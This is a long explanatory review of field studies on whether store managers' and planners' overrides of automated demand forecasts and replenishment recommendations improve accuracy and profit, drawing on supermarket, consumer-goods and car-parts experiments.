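*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence that managers can have good reasons for unexplained overrides. It examined orders, shipments and till data for 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers could change the orders that an automated system recommended, and they consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones.

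The researchers' analysis suggested that the managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales a store might gain by keeping products in stock more reliably, both of which the system left out.

Handling costs are easy to overlook because bringing an order forward doesn't change the number of cases. Suppose an employee can unpack 50 cases an hour, and the system schedules 200 cases for Wednesday and 500 for Saturday. The store needs four hours of unpacking on Wednesday and ten on Saturday, when it also needs the most cashiers. If the manager moves 150 cases to Wednesday, each day needs seven hours, but those cases spend three more days in the store. That is worthwhile for tinned tomatoes but not for strawberries, which spoil quickly.

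The changes managers made in the study depended on how large a case was compared with average demand, how much shelf space a product had, how much variety the store carried and how uncertain demand was. They also depended on errors in the system's allowance for seasonal patterns. Managers who were only reacting to last week's sales would have had little reason to move orders so systematically.

Even so, a rule that Van Donselaar and colleagues built from the managers' own past changes outperformed them, spreading the handling work more evenly with about the same average stock. The rule follows management coefficients theory, an old idea that experienced managers make sensible decisions on average but apply their reasoning inconsistently. A formula fitted to their decisions keeps the reasoning and removes much of the inconsistency.

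The overrides were therefore only partly reasonable. The concern for keeping products in stock is also hard to separate from fear of blame, because a manager who dreads a stock audit would also order early. Van Donselaar and colleagues had records of what managers ordered, but these can't show what the managers were worried about.

Other work supports moving orders away from peaks. Esade's *Reducing stress in the supply chain by ‘peak-shaving’ orders* describes a proof by Gijsbrechts and co-authors that, when extra transport capacity is expensive, manufacturers should use their ordinary capacity to restock before a predicted peak. Retail distribution centres can also benefit. In *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, ten Hagen used data from a retail chain to calculate that bringing orders forward could halve a distribution centre's capacity shortage without causing major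 problems in the stores.

Some commercial software now moves deliveries to quieter days automatically. According to RELEX Solutions' *The Challenge of Scale Without Structure*, a vendor's account of its own product, the retailer Prisma Peremarket uses the software to do this for dry goods and other long-lasting products. When the software already makes this adjustment, a manager who keeps moving orders out of habit corrects for the same problem twice.

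### Which remedy for the extra case

A reviewer can't tell from one extra case of strawberries why a manager overrode the forecast, but might be able to tell from a few months of overrides. The patterns below follow from how each cause works, but no study cited here has tested them as a set.

| Why she adds 10% | Pattern to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Increases follow sell-outs and cuts follow leftovers | Show her a longer sales history, and let the program decide how much weight her judgement gets |
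| Distrust | Changes grow after a large error, even for products the program forecasts well | Fix the cause of the error, give her feedback on her own changes and leave her a small right to adjust |
| Blame | Changes are nearly always upward, even when forecasts are accurate | Judge her on waste as well as shortages, in proportion to what each costs the retailer |
| Omitted cost | Larger orders on quiet days match smaller ones on busy days | Add the cost to the program, and allow the override until then |

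There is some evidence that when a manager reacts to noise, the algorithm should decide how much weight to give her judgement. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) found that human-guided learning was more accurate than letting people adjust forecasts freely. With human-guided learning, if the manager asked for an extra case, the algorithm would let her request affect the order only as far as her earlier signals had helped to predict sales.

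Distrust needs to be handled more carefully, because showing managers how well the program performs can increase it. In work by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a model's performance one forecast at a time became less willing to use it, even when it was outperforming human forecasters. Feedback on managers' own records looks more promising, given the results on hiring, although hiring is very different from forecasting retail demand.

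The wrong remedy can waste money or do harm. More training in forecasting won't change what a manager orders if she already accepts the forecast but fears an audit. Penalising waste may stop a manager from adding a case after every sell-out, but it won't help her tell a trend from a lucky week. If a manager was overriding the forecast to spread out the unpacking, taking away her right to override will mean that strawberries arrive on Saturday when nobody is free to shelve them.

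## What overrides do to the accuracy of demand forecasts

A manager may override a forecast because the council is closing a road, or because last week's strawberries sold out early. To find out whether such changes improve accuracy overall, researchers compare the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

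### Four companies with older software

The companies were a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 SKUs. In each case, the researchers had the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. The manufacturers forecast a month ahead and the retailer a week ahead. Head-office planners, rather than store managers, made the changes, and they usually agreed the final number in a meeting with marketing, production and sales staff.

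Planners changed 19% of all the forecasts, but the share varied widely between companies. The food manufacturer changed 92%, the drug company 63% and the cleaning-products company 61%, while the retailer changed only 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*), so they probably had no time to change more.

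The study measures accuracy by percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and sales, divided by sales. If the supermarket forecasts 60 punnets and sells 40, the error is 50%. The table covers only the forecasts that planners changed.

| Change | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
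| Manufacturers lowered it | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer raised it | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer lowered it | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Cuts improved accuracy on every measure. The manufacturers' increases reduced the median error but raised the mean, because a minority of very bad increases outweighed many modest improvements. About a third of their increases were too small, a third were too large, and a third were in the wrong direction. A change in the right direction improves a forecast as long as it is less than twice the software's error, so most of the damage came from increases in the wrong direction.

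The retailer's increases doubled the error, but Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often choosing how much to stock rather than forecasting demand. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the busiest weeks. About half of the increases were in the wrong direction, as one would expect if planners had added a safety margin to forecasts that were already about right. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well retail planners predict demand, though it is better evidence of what happens when a firm uses one number as both a forecast and a stock target.

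Measuring accuracy by percentage error also favours cuts. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but a forecast of 60 punnets when the shop sells 20 is wrong by 200%. The measure therefore exaggerates the harm from bad increases and the benefit of good cuts. But planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised forecasts, so this bias doesn't explain the whole difference. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts were in the wrong direction, compared with 51% and 21% at the retailer.

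Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the gain would have been more than 20 points if the companies had banned increases and kept the cuts. The larger figure is an average over the cuts alone, and the gain would have been about 9 points if averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that planners changed. That is still a large improvement, but a company that banned every increase could not allow for an event like the village fête.

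### How much of the gain came from weak software

The four companies' software used exponential smoothing or other simple methods, which Fildes and colleagues describe as far from the best practice of the time. Nobody had tuned the methods properly, so planners had many mistakes that were easy to correct.

When the retailer's planners lowered the software's forecasts, they reduced the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%. A naive forecast, which predicts that the next period's sales will equal the last period's, had an error of 24.5% for the same products. The planners' changes looked like an improvement only because the software's forecasts were poor, and the retailer could have done better by using last week's sales as the forecast.

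The manufacturers' planners did better. When they cut the software's forecasts, the mean error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. The naive forecast had a mean error of about 41%, so using it instead of the software's would have provided roughly a quarter of that gain. By median error, the naive forecast was worse than the software's and would have provided none of the gain. But a naive forecast is very easy to beat. Good modern software would probably have achieved more of the gain, although nobody can say how much without running it on the same data.

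This explanation also fits the study's finding that planners improved accuracy most when they moved a forecast in the same direction as the latest change in sales. These adjustments reduced the median error by 6 points when sales had just risen and 12 when they had just fallen, whereas adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that a promotion or other special event may already have begun to affect sales. Or the software may have been slow to follow sales, with planners correcting for the delay, in which case better software would make their adjustments unnecessary.

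### Later studies and AI forecasts

The largest later study used a much stronger baseline. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million forecasts that an AI provider's system made for a large European retailer in 2019. Each forecast was for one product in one store on one day. Price, freshness and discounts were important in explaining which forecasts planners changed. On average, their changes did not improve accuracy.

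The difference between increases and cuts persisted with AI forecasts. Large increases were common but often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. At this retailer, it was mainly the large cuts that were worth making, whereas the four-company study had suggested that large changes in general were.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Overrides typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of SKUs, with some variation between datasets. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts typically helped, particularly large ones. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the four-company study, so this isn't a fully independent check, but it shows that the earlier results were not unique to those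 companies.

Overrides should help most during promotions, because marketing staff know about a promotion before it appears in the sales figures. Planners at three of the four British companies named promotions as their main reason for changing forecasts. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) cites a 2013 study in which structured human changes during promotions improved accuracy. That result may not apply to a retailer whose software already receives the promotion calendar. Its planners would have to know something the software doesn't, such as that a rival is running a bigger discount in the same week.

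People also have fewer errors to correct when the software is better. McKinley and colleagues found that people adjust forecasts less as the algorithm improves, so a firm that replaces weak software can't assume that its planners will improve accuracy as much as before.

### A field experiment with three arrangements

In all of the studies above, people chose which forecasts to change, and the changed forecasts were compared with the software's originals. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, instead randomly assigned products to different amounts of human intervention. The forecasts were for 1,888 SKUs that a multinational consumer-goods company supplied to one of China's largest online retailers. Fifteen of the supplier's employees could change the forecasts, and each had more than four years' experience of forecasting for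 online retail.

The software combined a neural network with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. It took account of past demand, scheduled promotions and the retailer's own indications of what it would need over the next 13 weeks. The forecast went through six steps:

1. Match the retailer's product codes and data to the supplier's.
2. Estimate the retailer's share of demand, by region and distribution centre.
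3. Turn that share into a forecast for each SKU.
4. Decide how much weight to give the supplier's forecast and how much to give the retailer's.
5. Produce the adjusted 13-week forecast.
6. Review the result and release it for production and distribution planning.

The first arrangement, automation, covered 873 SKUs, and nobody changed anything. Under adjustable automation, which covered 746 SKUs, forecasters could intervene only at the two main steps, the second and fourth. Under augmentation, they took part in all six steps, which was so much work that the researchers limited it to 269 SKUs.

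Each SKU stayed in the same arrangement for 50 weeks, ending in April 2020, and Revilla and colleagues analysed the results for the last week. They measured error as a percentage of actual demand, for forecasts covering two weeks and 13 weeks. They classed a product as high-uncertainty if it had been on the market for less than six months. The table shows their estimates of average error, adjusted for price, turnover and product type.

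| Product and forecast | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For new products, full intervention, with people involved at every step, more than doubled the error compared with automation, while limited intervention made no statistically significant difference. For established products, limited intervention reduced the two-week error by 39%. Full intervention had no significant effect at two weeks but halved the error over 13 weeks.

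Revilla and colleagues attribute this to what people can learn from experience. Forecasters know an established product's history, so they can spot when something unusual is happening. Over a long period, they are also less likely to be distracted by the latest sales figures. They have little history to draw on for a new product, while the software can at least use patterns in the sales of other products.

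The result for established products over 13 weeks is less impressive than it looks, because the automated forecasts were so bad. The paper doesn't clearly describe its 13-week measure. If the automated forecasts' 159% is an ordinary percentage error, a forecast of zero for every product would have done better, with an error of 100%. If the figures are instead ratios of forecast to actual demand, 100% would be perfect and the automated forecasts were 59% too high on average. On either reading, the forecasters did well largely by correcting software that greatly overestimated demand, and augmentation came out best for established products and worst for new ones.

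The sample of new products was also small. New products made up 27% of all SKUs, so if their share was similar in each arrangement, only about 70 of them had full human intervention. The results come from a single week early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand was unusual. The experiment is good evidence that more human involvement can make forecasts worse, but the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

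A master's thesis from the same project, *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It compared the three arrangements with the supplier's old manual process and found that accuracy improved by at least 47%. Limited intervention did best overall, improving two-week accuracy by 53% and 13-week accuracy by 64%. If the 47% minimum includes full automation, as Ma's summary implies, most of these gains came from the software, and letting people intervene accounts for at most 6 of the 53 points and 17 of the 64.

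### Managers choose which forecasts to change

Managers tend to change the forecasts that are hardest to get right, so a retailer can't reliably judge their overrides by comparing the forecasts they changed with those they left alone.

Comparing only the final errors of changed and unchanged forecasts can make helpful overrides look harmful. At the British retailer, the software's mean error was 19.3% on the forecasts that nobody changed and 40.9% on those that planners lowered. The planners' changes reduced the second figure to 28.5%, a large improvement that still left these forecasts less accurate than the unchanged ones.

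The same problem affects comparisons between people. If one planner handles tinned tomatoes and another handles strawberries, the second will have larger errors even if she is more skilled. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, therefore measures each change against the previous version of the forecast for the same product and period. It also warns against comparing reviewers whose cases may have differed in difficulty.

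Comparing each forecast before and after the override solves this problem, but it shows only whether people improved the forecasts they chose to change. It can't show what would happen if the retailer asked them to review twice as many, since they may already have picked the ones they knew most about. It also can't show how well store managers would do if only head-office planners have been allowed to override forecasts.

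Random assignment is better for deciding whether to grant an override right, because it compares whole groups of products, including those that nobody would have chosen to change. But under augmentation, the forecasters in China had to take part in every step for every product assigned to them, and people who must review a forecast repeatedly may find more reasons to change it. The poor results for new products might therefore be evidence against compulsory involvement rather than against letting forecasters step in when they have useful information. Field experiments on car parts, including *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, also examine profit.

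### Empty shelves hide demand

Researchers usually judge a forecast by comparing it with sales, which fall short of demand when an item sells out. As a result, they can misjudge whether an override made the forecast more accurate.

Suppose customers want 60 punnets of strawberries on Saturday and the program forecasts exactly that, but the manager lowers the forecast to 40. Suppose also that the shop has no safety stock and orders only what the forecast calls for. It sells 40 punnets, and 20 customers go without. The sales records make the manager's forecast look perfect and the program's look 20 punnets too high, even though the program was right and her override lost the shop 20 sales.

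The opposite can happen when the manager raises a forecast. Suppose she expects a busy fête and raises Saturday's strawberry forecast from 60 punnets to 80, but the supplier is short and delivers only 62. The shop sells all 62, though customers would have bought 85. Measured against sales, the program missed by 2 punnets and the manager by 18, but measured against true demand, the program missed by 25 and she missed by 5.

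| Saturday | Program's forecast | Manager's forecast | Demand | Recorded sales | Better forecast by sales | Better forecast by demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cut | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | Manager's | Program's |
| Justified increase, short delivery | 60 | 80 | 85 | 62 | Program's | Manager's |

This casts some doubt on the most consistent finding in these studies, that cuts do better than increases. A cut reduces the order and makes a sell-out more likely, which limits recorded sales and makes the cut look correct. After an unnecessary increase, the shop has plenty of stock, so sales match demand and the records show exactly how wrong the increase was.

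Fildes and colleagues judged the four companies' forecasts against actual sales, and Revilla and colleagues describe no correction for products that sold out. How much this affected their results depends on how often products sold out. Safety stock would have prevented many sell-outs, especially after small cuts to the forecast, and a manufacturer may be able to record orders it can't fill straight away. So the advantage of cuts is probably real, but smaller than the published figures suggest, particularly for retailers.

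Leaving out the days when a product sold out would still bias the results against increases, because those tend to be the days of highest demand, when raising the forecast was most likely to be right. A retailer could instead use the time of the last sale to estimate what it would have sold with a full shelf. If the strawberries ran out at noon and the shop usually sells half its punnets by then, demand was probably about twice recorded sales.

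### Large changes or known events?

In these data, people improved accuracy most reliably when they lowered forecasts from simple software. They did less well when they raised forecasts, when the software was better, or when the product was new. Fildes and colleagues also found that overrides improved accuracy more for products with steadier sales, which fits the Chinese results for established products.

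The effect of an override's size is harder to interpret. The four-company study split overrides into two halves by size and counted how often the overrides in each half moved the forecast in the right direction.

| Change | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer raised it | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer lowered it | 77% | 82% |

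Fildes and colleagues treat the size of an override as a sign of how reliable the planner's information was. Fildes and Goodwin add that planners are likely to make a large change only for a good reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. They suspect that planners made many of the small changes just to show that they were doing their job.

This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't tell what the planners knew. At three of the four companies, the system had a place to record reasons for changes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their past changes from their own notes. The data therefore can't show directly which large changes were due to promotions and which to hunches.

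Other evidence suggests that a large change doesn't improve a forecast just because it is large. A change of two punnets can improve a forecast by at most two punnets, while a change of 30 can make it up to 30 punnets better or worse. Large increases didn't work as well as large cuts. They were often inaccurate at the European retailer, and in the four companies the tendency to forecast too high grew with the size of the change.

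Fildes and colleagues also used held-out data from the end of the period to test what would have happened if the companies had blocked the smaller half of all changes. For the manufacturers, the mean error would have risen from 42.5% to 45.1% on increases and from 29.8% to 36.0% on cuts. For the retailer, it would have stayed about the same on increases and risen from 23.6% to 27.0% on cuts. The median errors on increases would have fallen, so the rule had some benefit, but the small changes had evidently improved some forecasts.

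When the retailer's planners raised the software's forecasts in the test period, the mean error was 47.7%, compared with 30.3% for the software alone. A formula that gave new weights to the software's forecast and the planner's change reduced the error to 27.4%. Some of that gain may have come from correcting the software's own bias, but the planners may also have had some useful information and greatly overreacted to it. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets likewise found that correcting the bias in people's forecasts improved them.

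When large changes improved forecasts, forecasters' knowledge of a specific event is a better explanation than the size of the change. In laboratory studies reviewed by Fildes and colleagues, people often changed forecasts needlessly when they had no extra information, but tended to improve them when they had reliable information about an event the software had missed. Most large changes in real companies may not be based on such information. In pooled data from six studies, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues instead.

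If a coach company calls to say how many punnets its passengers will want on Saturday, the manager should add that number to the forecast, whether it is 30 or five. Rounding five up to 30 would make the change look bolder, but it would leave her with 25 more punnets than the passengers want.

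## What overrides do to profit and stock

The usual error measures don't show how much a forecasting mistake costs. They count a forecast that is 25 punnets too high the same as one that is 25 too low, and they give a part that earns almost nothing the same weight as one that earns a lot.

### Why a less accurate forecast can earn more

Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units. The shop loses £9 on every sale it misses and £1 on every unit left over, and it orders exactly what it forecasts.

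| Demand | Error if it forecasts 100 | Cost | Error if it forecasts 120 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | £20 | 40 | £40 |
| 100 | 0 | £0 | 20 | £20 |
| 120 | 20 | £180 | 0 | £0 |
| Average | 13.3 | £66.70 | 20 | £20 |

The forecast of 100 has the smaller average error and is right on average, while the forecast of 120 is 20 units too high. But ordering 120 costs less than a third as much as ordering 100. A manager who changed 100 to 120 would score worse on every accuracy measure and save the shop £46.70 on average.

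Her change saves money only because nobody has yet allowed for the cost of running out, which most ordering programs already do. If the program forecasts 100 and adds 20 units of safety stock, it orders 120. A manager who then raises the forecast to 120 makes the program order 140, and the average cost doubles from £20 to £40. Özdemir and Tenhiälä explain in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* that automated supermarket systems aim for the best balance between full shelves and the cost of holding stock. A manager who adds her own margin may therefore be counting the same risk twice.

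Some overrides save money without changing forecast accuracy, such as the early orders in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which moved work away from busy days. So a retailer has to measure profit directly to find out what the right to override is worth. Researchers have done this in two large field experiments on car parts, with opposite results.

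### Keeping parts that the software flagged for removal

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Car parts are hard to stock well. Each model of car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's own university, George Mason. Stores turn over their stock only about once a year, and a customer whose car won't start will go elsewhere rather than wait for an order.

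The retailer's software used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store. It then flagged parts that were performing too poorly to justify their shelf space. Merchants at head office could reject a flag and keep the part, and did so more than half the time.

For each part in the test, the retailer followed the merchant's decision in some stores and the software's recommendation in others, chosen at random. It followed the software in about 15% of the stores. Because the same part appeared in both groups of stores, a part that sold badly everywhere could not distort the comparison. The comparison also covers all the flagged parts in the test, including those that merchants agreed to remove, so it avoids the problem that managers choose which forecasts to change.

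The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main comparison used about 4,400 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. Profit included the cost of holding stock, which the retailer put at 25% of a part's purchase cost.

Merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average, but in most of the checks on this result the loss was significant only at the 10% level. The difference between new and old parts was much clearer. Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts new to the market (the growth stage) but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

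Kesavan and Kushwaha think that merchants knew more about new parts because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns how a new part is selling before the retailer has sold many. In interviews, the researchers heard that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

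The experiment didn't test that explanation, and there is a simpler one. A new part has few past sales, which can make it look like a part nobody wants. A merchant who kept every new part might have earned much of the same gain without speaking to a supplier. If so, the retailer could have got that gain by setting the software to keep new parts for a year or two.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

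*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, describes a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could override the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, but the algorithm still made the stock decision. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without human changes.

The experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers, with 24 merchants and 454,252 observations, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix*. The algorithm handled some SKUs alone, and merchants could adjust the forecasts for the rest. The two groups had similar profit margins, earlier stock levels, supplier sizes and shares of new products.

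As in the first experiment, the researchers' measure of profit allowed for holding costs and leftover stock. The appendix gives results in standard deviations of profit rather than in money or percentages, so its standard errors can't be used to put a margin of error around the 4.92%. The direction of the result is fairly secure, because automation did worse than automation with overrides in all seven of the appendix's robustness checks, which included changing the assumed holding cost and leaving out SKUs with no sales. The gap ranged from about 0.07 to 0.50 standard deviations. It was smallest when the researchers excluded the most extreme 2% of observations, which may mean that a few very profitable parts supplied much of the average gain.

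The results by margin support the same conclusion. Kesavan and colleagues ranked SKUs by their gross margin in the year before the experiment, calculated as units sold multiplied by profit per unit.

| SKUs ranked by gross margin | Effect of overrides on profit (standard deviations) | Share of total gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | +0.495 | 61.7% |
| Second tenth | +0.233 | 21.0% |
| Third tenth | +0.071 | 8.5% |
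| Fourth to sixth tenths | No clear effect | 6.2% |
| Seventh tenth | −0.041 | 1.5% |
| Eighth tenth | −0.026 | 0.7% |
| Ninth tenth | −0.006 (weak evidence) | 0.4% |
| Bottom tenth | No clear effect | 0.2% |

The top three tenths produced about 107% of the total gain, because overrides on the remaining SKUs lost a little money overall. On these figures, the chain could have had merchants review fewer than a third of its SKUs and earned slightly more. It could even have picked them in advance, since the ranking uses the previous year's sales. But a part that came out last month has no previous year, and new parts were among those that gained most, so the chain would need a separate rule for them. (There are other ways to limit override rights, and Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, examine the question with vending machines.)

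Overrides helped most for SKUs with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. Kesavan and colleagues interpret this in terms of merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. They suggest that merchants have more reason to take care over a high-margin SKU, more room to improve the forecast for a new one, and more to learn from a large supplier. When the researchers estimated the three effects together, the effect of being new was almost ten times that of having a large supplier, but only 521 SKUs, about 3% of the total, were new.

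There is a little direct evidence about motivation. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin SKUs and 79% of low-margin ones, by an average of 17% and 13% respectively. They gave slightly more attention to the profitable parts, but they changed most forecasts in both groups.

### More profit without more accuracy

In the same experiment, overrides raised profit on some products without making forecasts much more accurate. For established products, the mean squared error, scaled for the number of stores, was 2.26 without overrides and 2.25 with them, yet overrides clearly raised profit on those with high margins. They made no clear difference to profit on established products with low margins. For new products, overrides improved both profit and accuracy, cutting the scaled error from 5.98 to 2.35.

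Among established products, merchants seem to have improved the forecasts for high-margin parts, although the evidence is weak, and they may have made the forecasts for low-margin parts worse. These effects cancel out in the averages above, which count every SKU equally, but not in profit, because a better forecast for a high-margin part adds far more than a worse forecast for a low-margin part takes away. Profit and accuracy also differed for large suppliers' parts, where overrides increased profit without a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

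Kesavan and colleagues also checked whether merchants were simply correcting forecasts that were always too high or too low. They used nearly the same test as for the strawberry forecasts, in which overrides help if E[*ae*] is more than half of E[*a*²]. The merchants' changes had a variance of about 2,361 and an average of only 0.32, so increases and decreases roughly balanced out. Their covariance with the algorithm's errors was about 2,065, well above 1,181, which is half the variance and the threshold for overrides to help.

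The best factor by which to shrink all the changes is 2,065 divided by 2,361, or about 0.87. The merchants overreacted slightly, but shrinking their changes would have brought only a small further improvement. Their record was much better than that of the British retailer's planners when they raised forecasts.

The evidence still doesn't prove that the merchants had private information. They may have noticed that the algorithm was regularly too high for one type of part and too low for another. Those mistakes would cancel out on average, and the merchants' corrections would pass the test, but a programmer could fix the mistakes without asking a merchant about each part.

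### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments compared merchants' overrides with what the algorithm would have done alone, so a difference in baseline can't explain why one found a loss and the other a gain.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Keep a part flagged for removal (output) | Change the forecast the algorithm uses (input) |
| Products | More than 30,000 car parts, all flagged as poor performers | 17,476 car-part SKUs, new and established |
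| Comparison | The same part in different stores | Different parts, with and without overrides |
| Length | 12 months | Not given in the abstract or web appendix |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New products | Gain of more than 23% | Large gain |
| Retailer | US car-parts chain | US car-parts chain, possibly the same one |

Both experiments probably took place at the same retailer, though neither paper's abstract names it. George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working with the first study's retailer on further experiments, and *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* says the later study was also at an American car-parts chain. Even if the retailer is the same, the software may have improved between the experiments, and merchants who had seen the first result may have become more careful.

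New products can't account for the difference between the two experiments. They were only 3% of SKUs in the 2025 experiment, where established products with high margins also gained from overrides. In the 2020 experiment, overrides lost money on mature parts.

The researchers didn't test why the signs differ. One possible reason is that a changed forecast still goes through the algorithm, while a veto bypasses it. Suppose a part earns £40 in profit when it sells and costs £25 a year to hold. The software expects a store to sell 0.3 a year, but the merchant expects 0.5. If she enters 0.5 as the forecast, the algorithm still removes the part, because the expected profit of £20 is less than the holding cost. If she can veto the removal, she may keep the part because she is sure the software has underestimated demand. Even if she is right about demand, the store would lose £5 a year by keeping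 the part.

Merchants in the 2020 experiment could also use vetoes only to keep more parts than the software recommended, not to remove others. In the 2025 experiment, merchants lowered forecasts about as much as they raised them. Since planners in earlier studies did better when they lowered forecasts, being able to lower them may have helped.

A third possibility is that merchants had little chance of being right about the flagged parts. The software had already identified these parts as poor performers, often based on a long sales history. In the 2025 experiment, the SKUs also included parts that were being added to more stores.

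A study of a different stocking decision gives some support to the idea that overriding the output is harder. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes research by Choi, Forker and colleagues on a car-parts retailer whose managers could override a model's choice of parts for each store. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, so roughly four out of five overrides were probably wrong. The study also found that managers added more value when parts were new or demand was volatile. It wasn't an experiment and didn't measure profit.

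The direction of the override mattered less there than in the forecasting studies. Some of the retailer's stores belonged to independent owners, who wanted to tie up less cash in stock. For these stores, 37% of managers' overrides were downward, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. When managers cut stock to please the owners, they often left out parts that would have sold, so these cuts were no safer than increases.

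To separate these explanations, a retailer would have to randomly assign parts to two groups, then give the same merchants vetoes over one group and control of the forecast for the other. Until that is tested, the input-or-output explanation remains a guess, though it is the most useful one because a retailer can act on it without spending much.

Overrides helped with new products in both car-parts experiments, but in the Chinese online-retail experiment, full human involvement made forecasts for new products much worse. Perhaps early repairs under warranty predict later demand for a car part well, while a newly launched consumer product has no comparable early indicator. The compulsory reviews in the Chinese experiment may also have contributed. Contact with suppliers doesn't easily explain the difference, because the Chinese forecasters worked for the supplier.

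### Automatic orders in convenience stores

Store managers have less time for each decision than head-office merchants. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a Chinese chain that introduced an ordering system in some stores and left others unchanged. The system forecast sales simply by averaging those of recent days (a moving average), and managers could change the orders it recommended.

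In *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, an article from Xu's university, Chong adds that about 20 stores used the system for more than six months in 2019. Each store sold about 1,000 different items and was staffed by one or two people. Time spent on ordering fell from 72 minutes a day to about 45. Many managers began placing orders from home or on the way to work because they no longer had to walk round the shelves to see what was missing.

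The stores also kept products available more often. Li and colleagues report a 2.9% improvement in service levels without extra stock, and no harm to sales. Stores ordered sooner, while more stock remained, and bought less each time. For example, suppose a shop sells four bottles of iced tea a day and receives each order a day later. If it orders 18 bottles when six are left, stock swings between two and 20. If it orders 12 when nine are left, stock swings between five and 17. Average stock is 11 bottles either way, but the second approach leaves five bottles to spare when the delivery arrives instead of two.

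Managers often ordered popular items earlier than the system recommended, or in larger quantities. In interviews they said they expected demand to rise and that the system hadn't yet adjusted. A heatwave was one reason, since a moving average takes days to respond to hot weather. Chong mentions stores in business districts, where companies buy large amounts of snacks and drinks for events. With slow-selling items, managers were more likely to postpone an order because they feared being left with unsold stock.

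Li and colleagues conclude that managers' discretion complements a basic algorithm. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, apparently an earlier account of the same project, is much less favourable to managers. It describes a "compliance trap", in which managers did the most harm by departing from the recommendations when the algorithm was precise, but followed them more readily when it was imprecise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The paper suggests this happens because people rely on the system when demand is hard to predict and trust themselves when it seems easy.

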